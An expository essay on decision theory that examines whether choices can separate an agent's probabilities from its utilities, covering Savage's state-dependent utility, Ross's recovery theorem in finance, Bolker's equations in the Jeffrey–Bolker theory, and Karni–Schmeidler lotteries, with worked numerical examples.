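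If the observer keeps the full descriptions but gives up the miracles, the requirement that outcomes have constant value no longer does any work. Suppose that Mr. Smith would enjoy money half as much after his wife's death. We can describe his winnings as two different outcomes, $100 with his wife and $100 as a widower, and leave aside the value of her company, which no bet affects. All of the following descriptions then fit his bets:

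| Probability that she lives | Utility of $100 with his wife | Utility of $100 as a widower | Value of a $100 bet on her survival | Value of a $100 bet on her death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 2/3 | 75 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| 1/3 | 150 | 37.5 | 50 | 25 |

Each row gives each outcome a single utility, so each row counts as state-independent. An outcome that can occur in only one state must have a single utility, because there is no other state in which its value could differ. Baccelli makes the related observation that in some theories in Ramsey's tradition, no outcome is available in two different states. The problem of state-dependent utility cannot be stated in these theories, but that does not mean they have solved it.

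An observer who follows Savage's advice must therefore decide how fully to describe each outcome. If the description is brief enough for the outcome to occur in every state, its value may change with the state. Adding enough detail to fix the value may make the outcome impossible in most states, and the observer can then learn nothing from real choices about how its value compares with that of outcomes in other states.

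### Why Savage needs impossible acts

Savage's proof relies on moving outcomes from one state to another. This lets him compare the probabilities of different events by attaching the same prize to each, and place outcomes such as an omelet and a swim on one utility scale.

Gaifman and Liu distinguish two uses Savage makes of constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state. To derive probabilities from postulates P1 to P6, he needs only two constant acts, one better than the other. To derive utilities, he tacitly assumes that every outcome has a constant act. Gaifman and Liu credit Fishburn with noticing that the proof requires this assumption. Fishburn also pointed out that two states might have no possible outcomes in common, and he knew of no set of axioms that avoided the difficulty. In places, Savage has the agent rank every assignment of outcomes to states even when the sets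 of states and outcomes are each as large as the set of real numbers, which Gaifman and Liu call "exorbitant".

Replacing each outcome with a sum of money that the agent considers equally good would avoid impossible acts, since the cook could receive money whether or not the egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu object that it isn't clear what this equivalence means for a man who still has to finish making an omelet. They add that much of the appeal of Savage's theory is that it can evaluate things other than money and goods.

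They propose to keep only two constant acts, one better than the other, and to measure everything else against them. Suppose the two acts are receiving $20 and receiving nothing. Bets for $20 give the agent's probabilities in Savage's usual way, and might show that the cook thinks the sixth egg is 80% likely to be good. The observer then considers an act the cook could actually perform, such as one that yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and nothing if it is rotten. The cook therefore never has to imagine making an omelet from a rotten egg. The cook will rank some bet for $20 level with this act. If that bet is on an event with a probability of 0.4, the act has a utility of 0.4 on a scale where nothing is 0 and $20 is 1. Since the egg is good with a probability of 0.8, an omelet made from a good egg has a utility of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

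An act better than $20 has a utility above 1. The observer looks for an event such that the agent is indifferent between $20 for certain and a gamble that yields the better act if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. If the event has a probability of 1/3, the better act has a utility of 3. Gaifman and Liu show that this procedure works for preferences over simple acts, which have finitely many possible outcomes. Their result leaves out some cases with infinitely many outcomes, which seems a small loss for a theory of human decisions.

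Gaifman and Liu's result removes most of the miracles, but it doesn't make the probabilities more trustworthy. They still come from bets for $20, and the observer must assume that $20 is worth the same in every state. Gaifman and Liu require only that the agent's preference between the two constant acts be the same given any event. In the currency example, the pair $1 and nothing meets this condition, and so does the pair 100 yen and nothing, but the two pairs give different probabilities.

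Using fewer constant acts can also hide a violation of Savage's postulates. The cautious Mr. Smith gives his wife even odds of survival, and would value *x* dollars at *x* if she lives but only √*x* if she dies. He violates P4 because the odds his bets suggest depend on the prize. Bets for $25 suggest he puts her chance of survival at 25/(25 + 5), or about 83%, while bets for $100 suggest 100/(100 + 10), or about 91%. An observer who treats only $25 and nothing as constant acts would report 83% without noticing a problem, because there is no second prize to compare.

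*Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) starts from a similarly small stock of acts. It assumes two constant acts and that, for any act and any event, the agent can also rank the acts that result from substituting one of the two constant outcomes in that event. Savage's method of proof doesn't work here, because it requires expected utility to hold first for every simple act. Most outcomes have no constant act, so their utilities can't be derived from the ranking of constant acts. The theory instead takes the utilities of outcomes as given. This is reasonable for studying other features of choice under uncertainty, but it would not help an observer trying to discover the utilities.

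### Probabilities in market prices

Financial economists face the same problem when they try to infer what investors expect. A state price is the price today of a contract that pays one dollar in a particular state and nothing otherwise. Economists can estimate state prices from the prices of stock options. Dividing each state price by the price today of a dollar paid in every state gives numbers that add up to 1, called risk-neutral probabilities. These would be the beliefs of an investor who valued a future dollar equally in every state.

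Real investors probably don't value a dollar the same in every state, because it matters more after a crash than in a boom. QuantEcon's *The Recovery Theorem* describes risk-neutral probabilities as a blend of investors' beliefs about the future and their aversion to risk. In *The Recovery Theorem*, Ross (2015) notes that the risk-neutral probability of a 25% fall in the US stock market within a month is higher than the historical frequency of such falls. Investors may think a crash is more likely than it has been in the past, or they may be willing to pay a great deal for protection against one, and the prices alone don't show which. Separate estimates of risk aversion are little help, since Ross reports that they range from 2 or 3 to 500 on the usual scale, depending on the model and the data.

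These probabilities also depend on the unit, as the currency example suggests. Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman (2014), in *Misspecified Recovery*, compare two ways of finding risk-neutral probabilities for several years ahead. An economist can chain together the probabilities for single years, or divide the prices of contracts that pay out in the final year by the price of a guaranteed dollar in that year. The results differ if interest rates vary with the state of the economy.

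Sometimes a decision-maker needs the blend. Borovička and colleagues quote Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, who argued in 2012 that policymakers should base their outlook on risk-neutral probabilities. An official weighing a policy has to multiply the chance of a slump by how much an extra dollar would matter in one, and the prices already contain that product. Someone who wants to know whether investors expect a slump has to separate the two factors.

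### Ross's recovery theorem

Ross proved that under certain conditions state prices are enough to separate them. Consider an economy that is in either a boom or a slump each year, with the following state prices:

| State this year | Price of $1 next year in a boom | Price of $1 next year in a slump | Risk-neutral probability of a slump | Recovered probability of a slump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | $0.864 | $0.120 | 12.2% | 10% |
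| Slump | $0.384 | $0.480 | 55.6% | 50% |

Ross's main condition, transition independence, is that every price has the form

price = *δ* · [*h*(next state) / *h*(present state)] · probability

where *δ* reflects investors' impatience and *h* measures how much an extra dollar is worth to them in a state. Each state has a single value of *h*, whatever state came before it. The four prices then have to determine only four unknowns: the probability of a slump after a boom, the probability of a slump after a slump, the ratio of *h* in a slump to *h* in a boom, and *δ*. With *m* states there are *m*² prices and *m*² unknowns.

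To solve for them, Ross looks for an asset whose payoff depends only on the state and whose price is always the same fraction of what it would pay if the state didn't change. In this economy, the asset pays $1 in a boom and $0.80 in a slump. During a boom it costs 0.864 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.96, which is 96% of $1. During a slump it costs 0.384 + 0.8 × 0.48 = 0.768, which is 96% of $0.80. So *δ* is 0.96, and the payoffs are inversely proportional to *h*, which makes a dollar worth 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much in a slump as in a boom. The probability of a slump after a boom is therefore 0.12/(0.96 × 1.25), or 10%. The Perron–Frobenius theorem in matrix algebra guarantees that only one such asset, apart from its multiples, has a positive payoff in every state.

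The theorem also requires that there be no arbitrage (riskless profit) and that the economy can eventually move from any state to any other. Ross also needs prices for every starting state, but in any given year the market shows only the prices for the current one. Jensen, Lando and Pedersen (2019) say the missing prices belong to "parallel universes". Ross assumes that the same prices and probabilities apply at every date, so he can work out what one-year contracts would cost in other states from the prices of longer contracts.

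Under these assumptions, if the riskless interest rate is the same in every state, the recovered probabilities are exactly the risk-neutral ones, and the method implies that investors don't mind risk. Ross acknowledges that this looks odd. He attributes it to the finite number of states and shows that it need not hold in a model where asset values can grow without limit.

Borovička and colleagues object to transition independence. In the example above, investors might actually think that a slump has a 5% chance of following a boom and a 40% chance of following another slump. They would pay the same prices if they valued a future dollar in a slump about 2.6 times as much as one in a boom when the current state is a boom, and about 1.9 times as much when the current state is a slump. Ross's condition excludes these investors by requiring the two ratios to be equal, even though the prices are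 consistent with them.

Economists commonly use models with such investors. Ross assumes in effect that consumption fluctuates around a steady trend, so that the state of the economy determines the value of a dollar. If a slump lowers consumption permanently, that value depends on every slump so far, not just on whether there is one now. The condition can also fail when consumption returns to its trend. If investors have what economists call recursive preferences, their welfare depends on present consumption and on a risk-adjusted value of the whole future, so a slump does extra harm if it worsens the outlook. Ross states in a footnote that standard recursive preferences satisfy his condition, but Borovička and colleagues work through a case in which they don't. In that case, sufficiently risk-averse investors would appear to think bad prospects more likely than they really do.

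The prices do not determine a factor called a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value. Multiplying the probabilities by any positive martingale and dividing the value of a dollar by it leaves every price unchanged, much as reweighting leaves every act's expected utility unchanged. *Positive Eigenfunctions of Markovian Pricing Operators* (2014) also notes that Ross's condition amounts to assuming that this factor is always 1.

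Borovička and colleagues find that the identification of beliefs becomes tenuous if permanent changes are treated as temporary ones that fade very slowly, which would bring them within Ross's assumptions. They recommend using other evidence, such as the record of how often the economy has moved from one state to another, or independent information about how investors value money in different states. The historical record helps only if investors' beliefs match the actual frequencies, or if the economist knows how the two differ.

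## How does the Jeffrey–Bolker theory let belief and desire trade off?

Richard Jeffrey's theory does without Savage's impossible acts. Its agents rank only things they think might happen, and they keep their actual beliefs about what causes what. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the representation theorem. State-dependent utility causes no difficulty in this theory, because "I win $100 and it rains" and "I win $100 and it stays dry" are separate items in the ranking. But one ranking still usually fits many combinations of probability and utility. An observer can describe an agent as more confident that things will go well, as long as they also describe it as minding more if things go badly.

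### Acts, states and outcomes as propositions

Jeffrey presented the theory in *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965. In it, agents rank propositions, which are claims that may be true or false, such as "it will rain", "I carry an umbrella" and "I get wet". We can think of a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Savage would call the first claim a state, the second an act and the third an outcome, but Jeffrey doesn't need to sort them. An act is a proposition the agent can make true. *Framing Decision Problems* points out that the sorting depends on who is deciding, since rain is a state for a farmer and an outcome for a shaman who performs rain dances.

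An agent prefers one proposition to another if it would rather learn that the first is true. As Jeffrey notes in *Decision*, people can therefore prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one even if they know they can't affect the weather.

Jeffrey's word for the value of a proposition is desirability. It is the average value of the ways the proposition could be true, weighted by how probable each of them is if the proposition is true. Leaving the umbrella at home, for example, has the desirability

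*V*(leave) = *P*(rain | leave)·*V*(leave and rain) + *P*(dry | leave)·*V*(leave and dry)

where *P*(rain | leave) is the probability of rain given that the agent leaves the umbrella. If that probability is 20% and getting wet is worth −10, the result is −2, as it was for the first umbrella agent. The difference from Savage is that the probability of a state can vary with the act.

This makes some ordinary decisions easier to describe. People who buy health insurance may take less care of themselves, so their chance of staying healthy depends on whether they buy it. They may also need money more when they are ill. *Framing Decision Problems* explains that someone using Savage's theory would have to redescribe both the states and the outcomes until neither effect remained, whereas someone using Jeffrey's can simply write down the probability of illness given the purchase and the desirability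 of being ill with insurance.

The formula also gives the same answer however finely we divide the possibilities. Suppose a swim with friends is worth 10 without a cramp and −20 with one, and the chance of a cramp is 10%. The swim's desirability is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. The −20 is itself an average, because a swimmer with a cramp might drown. If drowning is worth −2,000 and has a 1% chance given a cramp, and a cramp without drowning is worth 0, the finer calculation is 0.9 × 10 + 0.099 × 0 + 0.001 × (−2,000), which is also 7. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, considers this property essential. Savage's formula is certain to be right only in the grand world, but people make decisions in small worlds.

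A drawback of the Jeffrey–Bolker theory is that every desirability depends on beliefs as well as wants. Jeffrey gives the example of someone who prefers death to dishonour and intends to commit suicide if dishonoured. This person gives a probability of 33% to each of three cases: dying dishonoured (worth 0), dying with honour (1) and living with honour (10). The remaining 1% goes to living in dishonour, which is worth −100. Death has a desirability of 0.5 and dishonour −2.9, so death is the better news. Even so, staying alive has a higher desirability (6.8) than keeping their honour (5.5). Since they would kill themselves if dishonoured, news that they will be alive tomorrow almost guarantees that they will have their honour too.

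### Bolker's conditions

Bolker proved the underlying mathematics in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) and applied it to Jeffrey's theory in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). Broome explains the conditions to economists in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (1990).

The Jeffrey–Bolker theory assumes that the agent ranks every proposition in a complete Boolean algebra except the impossible one. In such an algebra, putting "not" in front of a proposition, or joining several with "or", even infinitely many, always gives another proposition in the algebra. The algebra must also be atomless, which means that every proposition except the impossible one divides into narrower possibilities. "I swim and get a cramp" divides according to whether I drown, and each part divides further without end. Therefore,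 no proposition describes an outcome so fully that its value no longer depends on what the agent believes.

The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity means roughly that if a sequence of ever broader or ever narrower propositions approaches *X*, their places in the ranking approach *X*'s.

The averaging condition is that if *X* and *Y* can't both be true and the agent prefers *X* to *Y*, then "*X* or *Y*" ranks strictly between them. If the agent is indifferent between *X* and *Y*, it is also indifferent between each of them and "*X* or *Y*". This is much weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition about mixing lotteries, because Jeffrey's agents combine *X* and *Y* only in proportion to the probabilities they already assign them. Averaging also implies that no proposition in the ranking has probability zero, since if *Y* did, "*X* or *Y*" would be exactly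 as desirable as *X*.

The last condition, impartiality, lets an observer compare probabilities. Samet and Schmeidler (2018), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, use the example of a researcher who has sent a paper to a journal and cares only whether it is accepted, returned for revisions or rejected. "Acceptance" and "acceptance, with Alice as a referee" are equally desirable to her, but the second is less probable. An observer can detect this from her preferences by joining each to the less desirable outcome of revisions. Suppose that acceptance is worth 10 and has a probability of 0.3, that revisions are worth 0 and have a probability of 0.3, and that acceptance with Alice as a referee has a probability of 0.1. "Acceptance or revisions" is worth 3/0.6 = 5, while "acceptance with Alice, or revisions" is worth 1/0.4 = 2.5. She therefore prefers the first, but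 she would be indifferent if the two kinds of acceptance were equally probable.

Impartiality requires this test of equal probability to give the same answer whichever third proposition we use, as long as it doesn't overlap with the two we are comparing and differs from them in desirability. Broome objects that we can see why the test reveals equal probabilities only if we already assume that the agent averages values by probability, which is what the theorem is supposed to establish. He adds that Savage's P4 has the same defect. In a talk named after Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision*, Bolker (1998) calls impartiality a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles".

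The test works directly only when the two propositions are equally desirable. Suppose a researcher thinks acceptance is better than revisions, and we join each to rejection to compare their probabilities. If the researcher prefers "acceptance or rejection" to "revisions or rejection", that may be because acceptance is more probable than revisions or only because it is better. If the researcher has the opposite preference, acceptance must be less probable, because the better outcome could not otherwise produce the worse combination. Many comparisons between good and bad possibilities are inconclusive, and the observer has some freedom in assigning their probabilities.

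### Bolker's two theorems

Bolker's existence theorem shows that any ranking that meets these conditions can be represented by a probability function *P* and a desirability function *V*. The agent prefers *X* to *Y* exactly when *V*(*X*) is greater than *V*(*Y*), and *V* averages in the way described above. The proof constructs *P* and the product *P*(*X*)·*V*(*X*), which adds up over incompatible propositions as probabilities do but can be negative. Desirability is this product divided by the probability.

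In Jeffrey's theory, we divide the total for *X* by the probability of *X*, so changing the probabilities also changes the divisor. Only some changes to the probabilities keep the results in the same order. This rules out most of the reweighting that was possible in Savage's theory, where the observer only had to keep each act's total unchanged.

To describe them, it helps to set the desirability of the tautology at 0. The tautology is a proposition that is bound to be true, such as "it will rain or it won't". News better than no news at all then has a positive desirability, and worse news has a negative one. We also choose some desirable proposition and set its value at 1. If *P* and *V* represent the ranking, so do

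*P*′(*X*) = *P*(*X*)·(1 + *cV*(*X*))

*V*′(*X*) = *V*(*X*)·(1 + *c*) / (1 + *cV*(*X*))

for any number *c* that keeps 1 + *cV*(*X*) positive for every *X* in the ranking. Joyce calls these Bolker's equations. When *c* is positive, the new probabilities are higher for good news and lower for bad news.

*P*′ is a probability function. Multiplying out the first equation gives *P*′(*X*) = *P*(*X*) + *c*·*P*(*X*)*V*(*X*). Both terms are additive over incompatible propositions, so *P*′ is too. The tautology has probability 1 and desirability 0, so its new probability is 1 + 0 = 1. *P*′ is never negative, because 1 + *cV*(*X*) is always positive.

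Multiplying the two equations together gives *P*′(*X*)*V*′(*X*) = (1 + *c*)·*P*(*X*)*V*(*X*). The new product is just the old one in a different unit, so it is still additive, and *V*′ is a proper weighted average under *P*′. The order of desirabilities survives as well, because a little algebra gives

*V*′(*X*) − *V*′(*Y*) = (1 + *c*)·(*V*(*X*) − *V*(*Y*)) / [(1 + *cV*(*X*))·(1 + *cV*(*Y*))]

Both factors in the denominator are positive, and so is 1 + *c*, since some proposition has desirability 1. The new difference therefore has the same sign as the old one.

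Bolker's uniqueness theorem shows that these are the only representations, apart from changes of zero and unit. If we leave the zero and unit open, the general rule is *V*′ = (*aV* + *b*)/(*cV* + *d*), where *ad* − *bc* is positive and the new probabilities must still be positive and total 1. This is a fractional linear transformation, and it is positive affine when *c* is 0. Samet and Schmeidler mention that the logician Kurt Gödel suggested the linear structure behind these representations to Jeffrey.

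The observer thus has far less freedom than in Savage's theory with state-dependent utility, where each extra state adds another number to choose. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, the observer chooses only *c*, however many possibilities there are, and must multiply the probabilities of equally desirable propositions by the same factor.

### Good, neutral and bad news

Suppose that an agent is waiting for one of three pieces of news. The good news has a probability of 0.3 and a desirability of 1, the neutral news 0.4 and 0, and the bad news 0.3 and −1. With *c* = 0.5, Bolker's equations give the following values:

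| Proposition | *P* | *V* | *P*′ | *V*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.30 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Good or neutral | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Neutral | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Good or bad | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Good, neutral or bad | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neutral or bad | 0.70 | −0.43 | 0.55 | −0.82 |
| Bad | 0.30 | −1 | 0.15 | −3 |

Both descriptions give the same ranking. In the first, the agent thinks neutral news is more likely than good news, and would be as pleased by the good news as upset by the bad. In the second, it thinks good news is more likely than neutral news. It also thinks bad news is less likely than it does in the first description, but would mind it three times as much.

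The example is finite to keep the arithmetic simple, but Bolker's theorem needs an atomless algebra. With only these seven propositions, the ranking fits even more descriptions than the theorem allows. For example, probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 with the original desirabilities would also produce it, although the theorem excludes them because no value of *c* changes the probability of neutral news. The observer could rule them out too if the agent also ranked finer possibilities, such as neutral news on a day when an unrelated coin lands heads. Since "neutral" and "good or bad" are equally desirable, the observer could apply the equal-probability test to pieces of them, which would show that their probabilities are in the ratio 2 to 3.

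Samet and Schmeidler describe the trade-off in terms of optimism. In one example, three outcomes each have probability 1/3 and have utilities of 0, 1/2 and 1. Probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 with utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 give the same ranking of events. This is again Bolker's transformation with *c* = 0.5, on a different scale. We could say that the researcher thinks acceptance, revisions and rejection equally likely and values revisions halfway between the other two, or that she is more hopeful about acceptance but would be fairly content with revisions. Samet and Schmeidler prove that, with three or more ranked outcomes, the possible probabilities run from less to more optimistic, and the more optimistic ones always go with utilities that make improvement matter less at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

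### How far can the probabilities move?

The limits on *c* come from the most and least desirable propositions. If the highest desirability is *M* and the lowest is −*m*, then 1 + *cM* and 1 − *cm* must both be positive, so

−1/*M* < *c* < 1/*m*

In the example with three pieces of news, *M* and *m* are both 1, so *c* can be anything between −1 and 1. The probability of good news is 0.3·(1 + *c*), so it can be anything between 0 and 0.6. The probability of bad news is 0.6 minus the probability of good news.

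If desirabilities come arbitrarily close to *M* without reaching it, *c* can also equal −1/*M*. Suppose *M* is 2, so that *c* = −0.5. A desirability of 1 then stays at 1, but 1.9 becomes 19 and 1.99 becomes 199, and there is no longer an upper limit. To compensate, the probability of a proposition whose desirability was 1.99 falls to half a percent of what it was. The same ranking can therefore be represented with or without an upper limit on desirability. Broome concludes that unbounded desirability need not mean extremely strong desire.

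A transformation can also impose an upper limit on desirabilities that had none. Suppose that desirability has no upper limit but never falls below −1. A negative *c* would now give some very desirable proposition a negative probability, but *c* = 0.5 is still allowed. The new desirability, 1.5*V*/(1 + 0.5*V*), stays below 3 however large *V* becomes.

The value of *c* has to be 0 only when desirabilities are unbounded both above and below. Suppose an agent's values for possible worlds follow a bell curve around 0. Very good and very bad worlds are improbable, but propositions can be arbitrarily good or bad for the agent. Even *c* = 0.01 would give a negative probability to any proposition with a desirability below −100, and *c* = −0.01 would do the same to any proposition above 100. Such an agent's ranking fixes its probabilities completely, and its desirabilities up to a positive affine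 transformation.

Most expected-utility theories don't allow unbounded utility, because of the St Petersburg paradox. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays a prize worth 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the game's expected utility (1/2 × 2, 1/4 × 4, 1/8 × 8), so the total is infinite. Jeffrey's theory avoids the paradox because the agent doesn't have to rank gambles that attach arbitrary chances to prizes. Joyce still thinks the paradox gives rational agents a compelling reason not to have unbounded preferences, and he expects non-uniqueness to be the norm. He proposes adding axioms about belief itself.

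Relying on unboundedness would be awkward even if unbounded preferences were rational. Broome observes that nobody has given an intuitive account of what is special about these preferences. A bounded ranking can also always have something better and something worse, so that feature isn't enough to set them apart. Jeffrey found a necessary and sufficient condition, but Broome considers it opaque. An observer also couldn't establish unboundedness by asking about only finitely many propositions, because any finite list has a best and a worst item.

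According to Broome, Bolker and Jeffrey explained that their theory determines less than others do because the others start from more preferences, including preferences about gambles that may be causally impossible. Joyce says that the other theories' uniqueness results are "mostly smoke and mirrors", because they need very rich sets of prospects. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the problem with a theory of Fishburn's, which requires an act that can reverse the agent's preference between any two events. A person would have to be able to do something that made them prefer an asteroid destroying all life within five minutes to a thousand years of peace and happiness. Bolker's theorem needs no such acts. This seems a fair defence of Jeffrey's theory as an account of preference, but it doesn't help an observer who wants to know which value of *c* is correct.

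### Events as arrows

The trade-off is easier to see in a drawing. In *Bayesian Utility* (2009), Vladimir Nesov proposed plotting each event as a point with two coordinates, its probability and its probability times its utility. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski later developed the idea into a general picture of preference.

We can draw each proposition *X* as an arrow from the origin that extends right by *P*(*X*) and up by *P*(*X*)·*V*(*X*), or down if *X* is bad news. The arrow's slope is *V*(*X*), so the agent prefers arrows with greater slopes. In the example above, good news is the arrow (0.3, 0.3), neutral news is (0.4, 0) and bad news is (0.3, −0.3).

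When *X* and *Y* can't both be true, we get the arrow for "*X* or *Y*" by adding their arrows end to end. For example, the arrow for "good or neutral" is (0.7, 0.3). The sum of two arrows always points in a direction between them, which is the averaging condition.

Bolker's equations slide every point sideways in proportion to its height, and then rescale the heights. With *c* = 0.5, the good arrow becomes (0.45, 0.45), the neutral arrow stays where it was and the bad arrow becomes (0.15, −0.45). Sliding the points changes the angles between arrows but not their order from steepest to least steep. Because 1 + *cV*(*X*) must be positive, every arrow must still point to the right. If there are arrows arbitrarily close to straight up and others arbitrarily close to straight down, any slide pushes one of them past the vertical and gives it a negative probability, so *c* must be 0.

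Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, describes the same geometry more abstractly. He considers the additive functions that are linear combinations of *P* and the product *PV*. If only one of these, up to scaling, is positive for every proposition, it is the only possible probability function. Otherwise there is a range of candidates. He also shows that impartiality makes two dimensions enough. Rankings that satisfy the averaging condition but not impartiality can need more, and he asks whether a useful decision theory could be built on three.

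As in Savage's theory, new information doesn't determine which description to choose. If the agent learns that the news isn't bad, we keep only the arrows for good and neutral news and rescale them. The probability of good news rises to 0.3/0.7, or 43%, in one description and to 0.45/0.85, or 53%, in the other. The slopes stay in the same order, so the two descriptions still give the same preferences.

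*Bayesian Utility* concludes that there is "nothing inherently 'epistemic' about P", meaning that nothing in the ranking identifies *P* as the part that describes belief. This is true when *c* can vary, but something else about the agent might still identify *P* as belief.

### The two paths

Demski uses the arrows in an example about choosing a path. A traveller is in one of two equally probable worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a rich and generous city, worth 1, and the right path leads to badlands full of bandits, worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village, worth 0.5, and the left path to a nasty swamp, worth −0.5. The traveller hasn't yet decided and gives each of the four combinations of path and world a probability of 0.25. Demski rotates the arrows, but Bolker's equations with *c* = −0.5 show the same effect:

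| Proposition | *P* | *V* | *P*′ | *V*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left in Left World | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Go right in Left World | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.33 |
| Go left in Right World | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.20 |
| Go right in Right World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.33 |
| Go left | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.14 |
| Go right | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.5625 | −0.11 |

The traveller goes left in both descriptions. In the first, the choice of path is not evidence about which world it is. In the second, the two worlds are still equally probable overall, but going left is evidence of being in Right World, where left is the wrong way. The probability of Left World is 0.125/0.4375, or 29%, if the traveller goes left, and 0.375/0.5625, or 67%, if the traveller goes right. Left is still the better choice because choosing well matters two and a half times as much in Left World as in Right World, up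 from twice as much in the first description.

One might reply that the second description is absurd, since a traveller's choice of path is no evidence of which world it is. If we require the path and the world to be independent, the observer can no longer choose between descriptions. The probability of being in Left World and going left is 0.25·(1 + *c*). Independence requires this to equal the probability of going left, 0.5·(1 + 0.25*c*), multiplied by the probability of Left World, which is always 0.5. The two are equal only if *c* = 0.

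This reply works, but it relies on a claim about the traveller's beliefs. The ranking fits both a traveller who thinks the path and the world are independent and one who thinks they are connected. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* makes a similar point about the philosopher Allan Gibbard's work. Gibbard added to Savage's axioms the requirement that agents be certain their acts don't influence the states, so the theorem no longer rests on preferences alone.

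Independence isn't always a reasonable assumption, either. In the late 1950s, the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might incline people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Jeffrey describes a smoker who believes this and thinks the chance of cancer is 9.3% for someone who continues smoking and 2.5% for someone who quits. The smoker doesn't believe quitting would protect anyone, but still regards it as a sign of not having the gene. An observer who assumed that the smoker's choice and the gene were independent would get these beliefs wrong.

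In such cases, Jeffrey's original theory recommends quitting if the good news about the gene outweighs the pleasure of smoking. Causal decision theorists reply that an agent should consider only what an act would bring about, so the smoker might as well continue. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) finds violations of Bolker's axioms in the familiar examples of this kind. Broome accepts that these violations may count against Jeffrey's theory as a guide to decisions, but argues that they don't affect it as a theory of how good or bad a proposition's truth would be.

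The dispute matters here because Bolker's equations preserve only Jeffrey's ranking. Suppose that a safe path is worth 0.1 in either world, that a risky path is worth 0.9 in the first world and −1.1 in the second, and that all four combinations again have a probability of 0.25. The safe path is better by both theories, at 0.1 against −0.1. Applying the equations with *c* = −0.5 changes the value of the safe path to 0.053, the values of the risky path to 0.818 and −0.355, and the probability of the first world to 37.5%. Jeffrey's formula still favours the safe path. But a causal decision theorist weights the results by the overall probabilities of the worlds, and so would value the risky path at 0.375 × 0.818 − 0.625 × 0.355 = 0.085 and take it. An observer who knew that a traveller chose in this way could use the choice of path to help distinguish two descriptions that agree about which news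 the traveller would rather hear.

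## Which further choices would fix the beliefs?

In one description of the agent waiting for news, it would mind bad news as much as it would enjoy good news, and in the other, three times as much. An observer could distinguish the two by asking whether the agent would rather have neutral news or let a fair coin decide between good and bad news. In the first description, the coin toss is worth (1 − 1)/2 = 0, the same as neutral news, so the agent is indifferent. In the second, it is worth (1 − 3)/2 = −1, so the agent prefers neutral news. The coin helps because it replaces the agent's own probabilities, which the observer doesn't know, with a known one.

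Jeffrey left such gambles out of his theory, but economists working in Savage's framework have been more willing to ask for extra choices, or to look for real situations that provide them. In that framework, reweighting never changes the product of probability and utility in any state. To separate the two factors, the observer has to see what the agent chooses when the probability of a state changes while the utilities stay fixed.

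### Lotteries that decide the state

In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, Karni and Schmeidler (1980) ask the agent for two rankings. The first is of ordinary acts, whose outcomes can include lottery tickets. The second is of lotteries over outcome–state pairs, in which the lottery determines the state as well as the outcome.

In their example, a football fan can watch a game in an open stadium or at home on television, and doesn't know whether it will rain. Going to the stadium is an act. A 15% chance of watching in the stadium in the rain and an 85% chance of watching there in fine weather is a lottery over outcome–state pairs. The fan might decide to stay at home unless the forecast puts the chance of rain below 10%. At 10%, then, the two options are equally good, so the utility the fan loses by being in the stadium rather than at home in the rain is nine times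 the utility gained by being there in fine weather. If the fan then goes to the stadium without hearing a forecast, the fan must think rain is less than 10% likely. How much the fan dislikes rain in itself doesn't affect this inference, because the chance of rain is the same either way.

The same method works for an agent who is indifferent between winning a prize if it rains and winning it if it stays dry. The agent might think rain is 50% likely and gain 10 from the prize in either case, or think rain is 80% likely and gain 6.25 from the prize in rain and 25 in dry weather. If the agent supposes that a fair coin will decide the weather, it will still be indifferent if it has the first set of beliefs and values, but will prefer to win in dry weather if it has the second. With the second set, it would be indifferent only if the stipulated chance of rain were 80%, matching its own belief.

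Karni and Schmeidler assume that both rankings satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and they connect the rankings with a consistency axiom. The axiom applies to two acts that differ only in what they yield in one state. Each act becomes an outcome–state lottery when the states are given positive probabilities, which must be the same for both acts. The agent must rank the lotteries as it ranks the acts, unless it considers the state where the acts differ impossible. A fan who would rather be at home than in the stadium if it rains must therefore have the same preference between the lotteries, whatever positive chance of rain they specify.

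Their proof derives the probabilities by comparing two sets of numbers. The ranking of outcome–state lotteries gives a utility *u*(*x*, *s*) for each outcome *x* in each state *s*, all on a single scale. The ranking of acts gives another number, *w*(*x*, *s*), that combines the utility with the agent's probability for the state. If we keep everything outside state *s* fixed, both sets of numbers rank lottery tickets within *s*, and consistency requires the two rankings to agree. Since von Neumann and Morgenstern utilities for the same ranking can differ only in zero and unit,

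*w*(*x*, *s*) = *c*(*s*)·*u*(*x*, *s*) + *d*(*s*)

The constant *d*(*s*) does not affect the choice between acts, because it is added to the value of every act. Dividing each *c*(*s*) by their sum gives the probabilities. In the prize example, the ranking of acts gives the prize a weight of 5 in each state. If the outcome–state lotteries show gains of 6.25 in rain and 25 in dry weather, then *c* is 5/6.25 = 0.8 for rain and 5/25 = 0.2 for dry weather.

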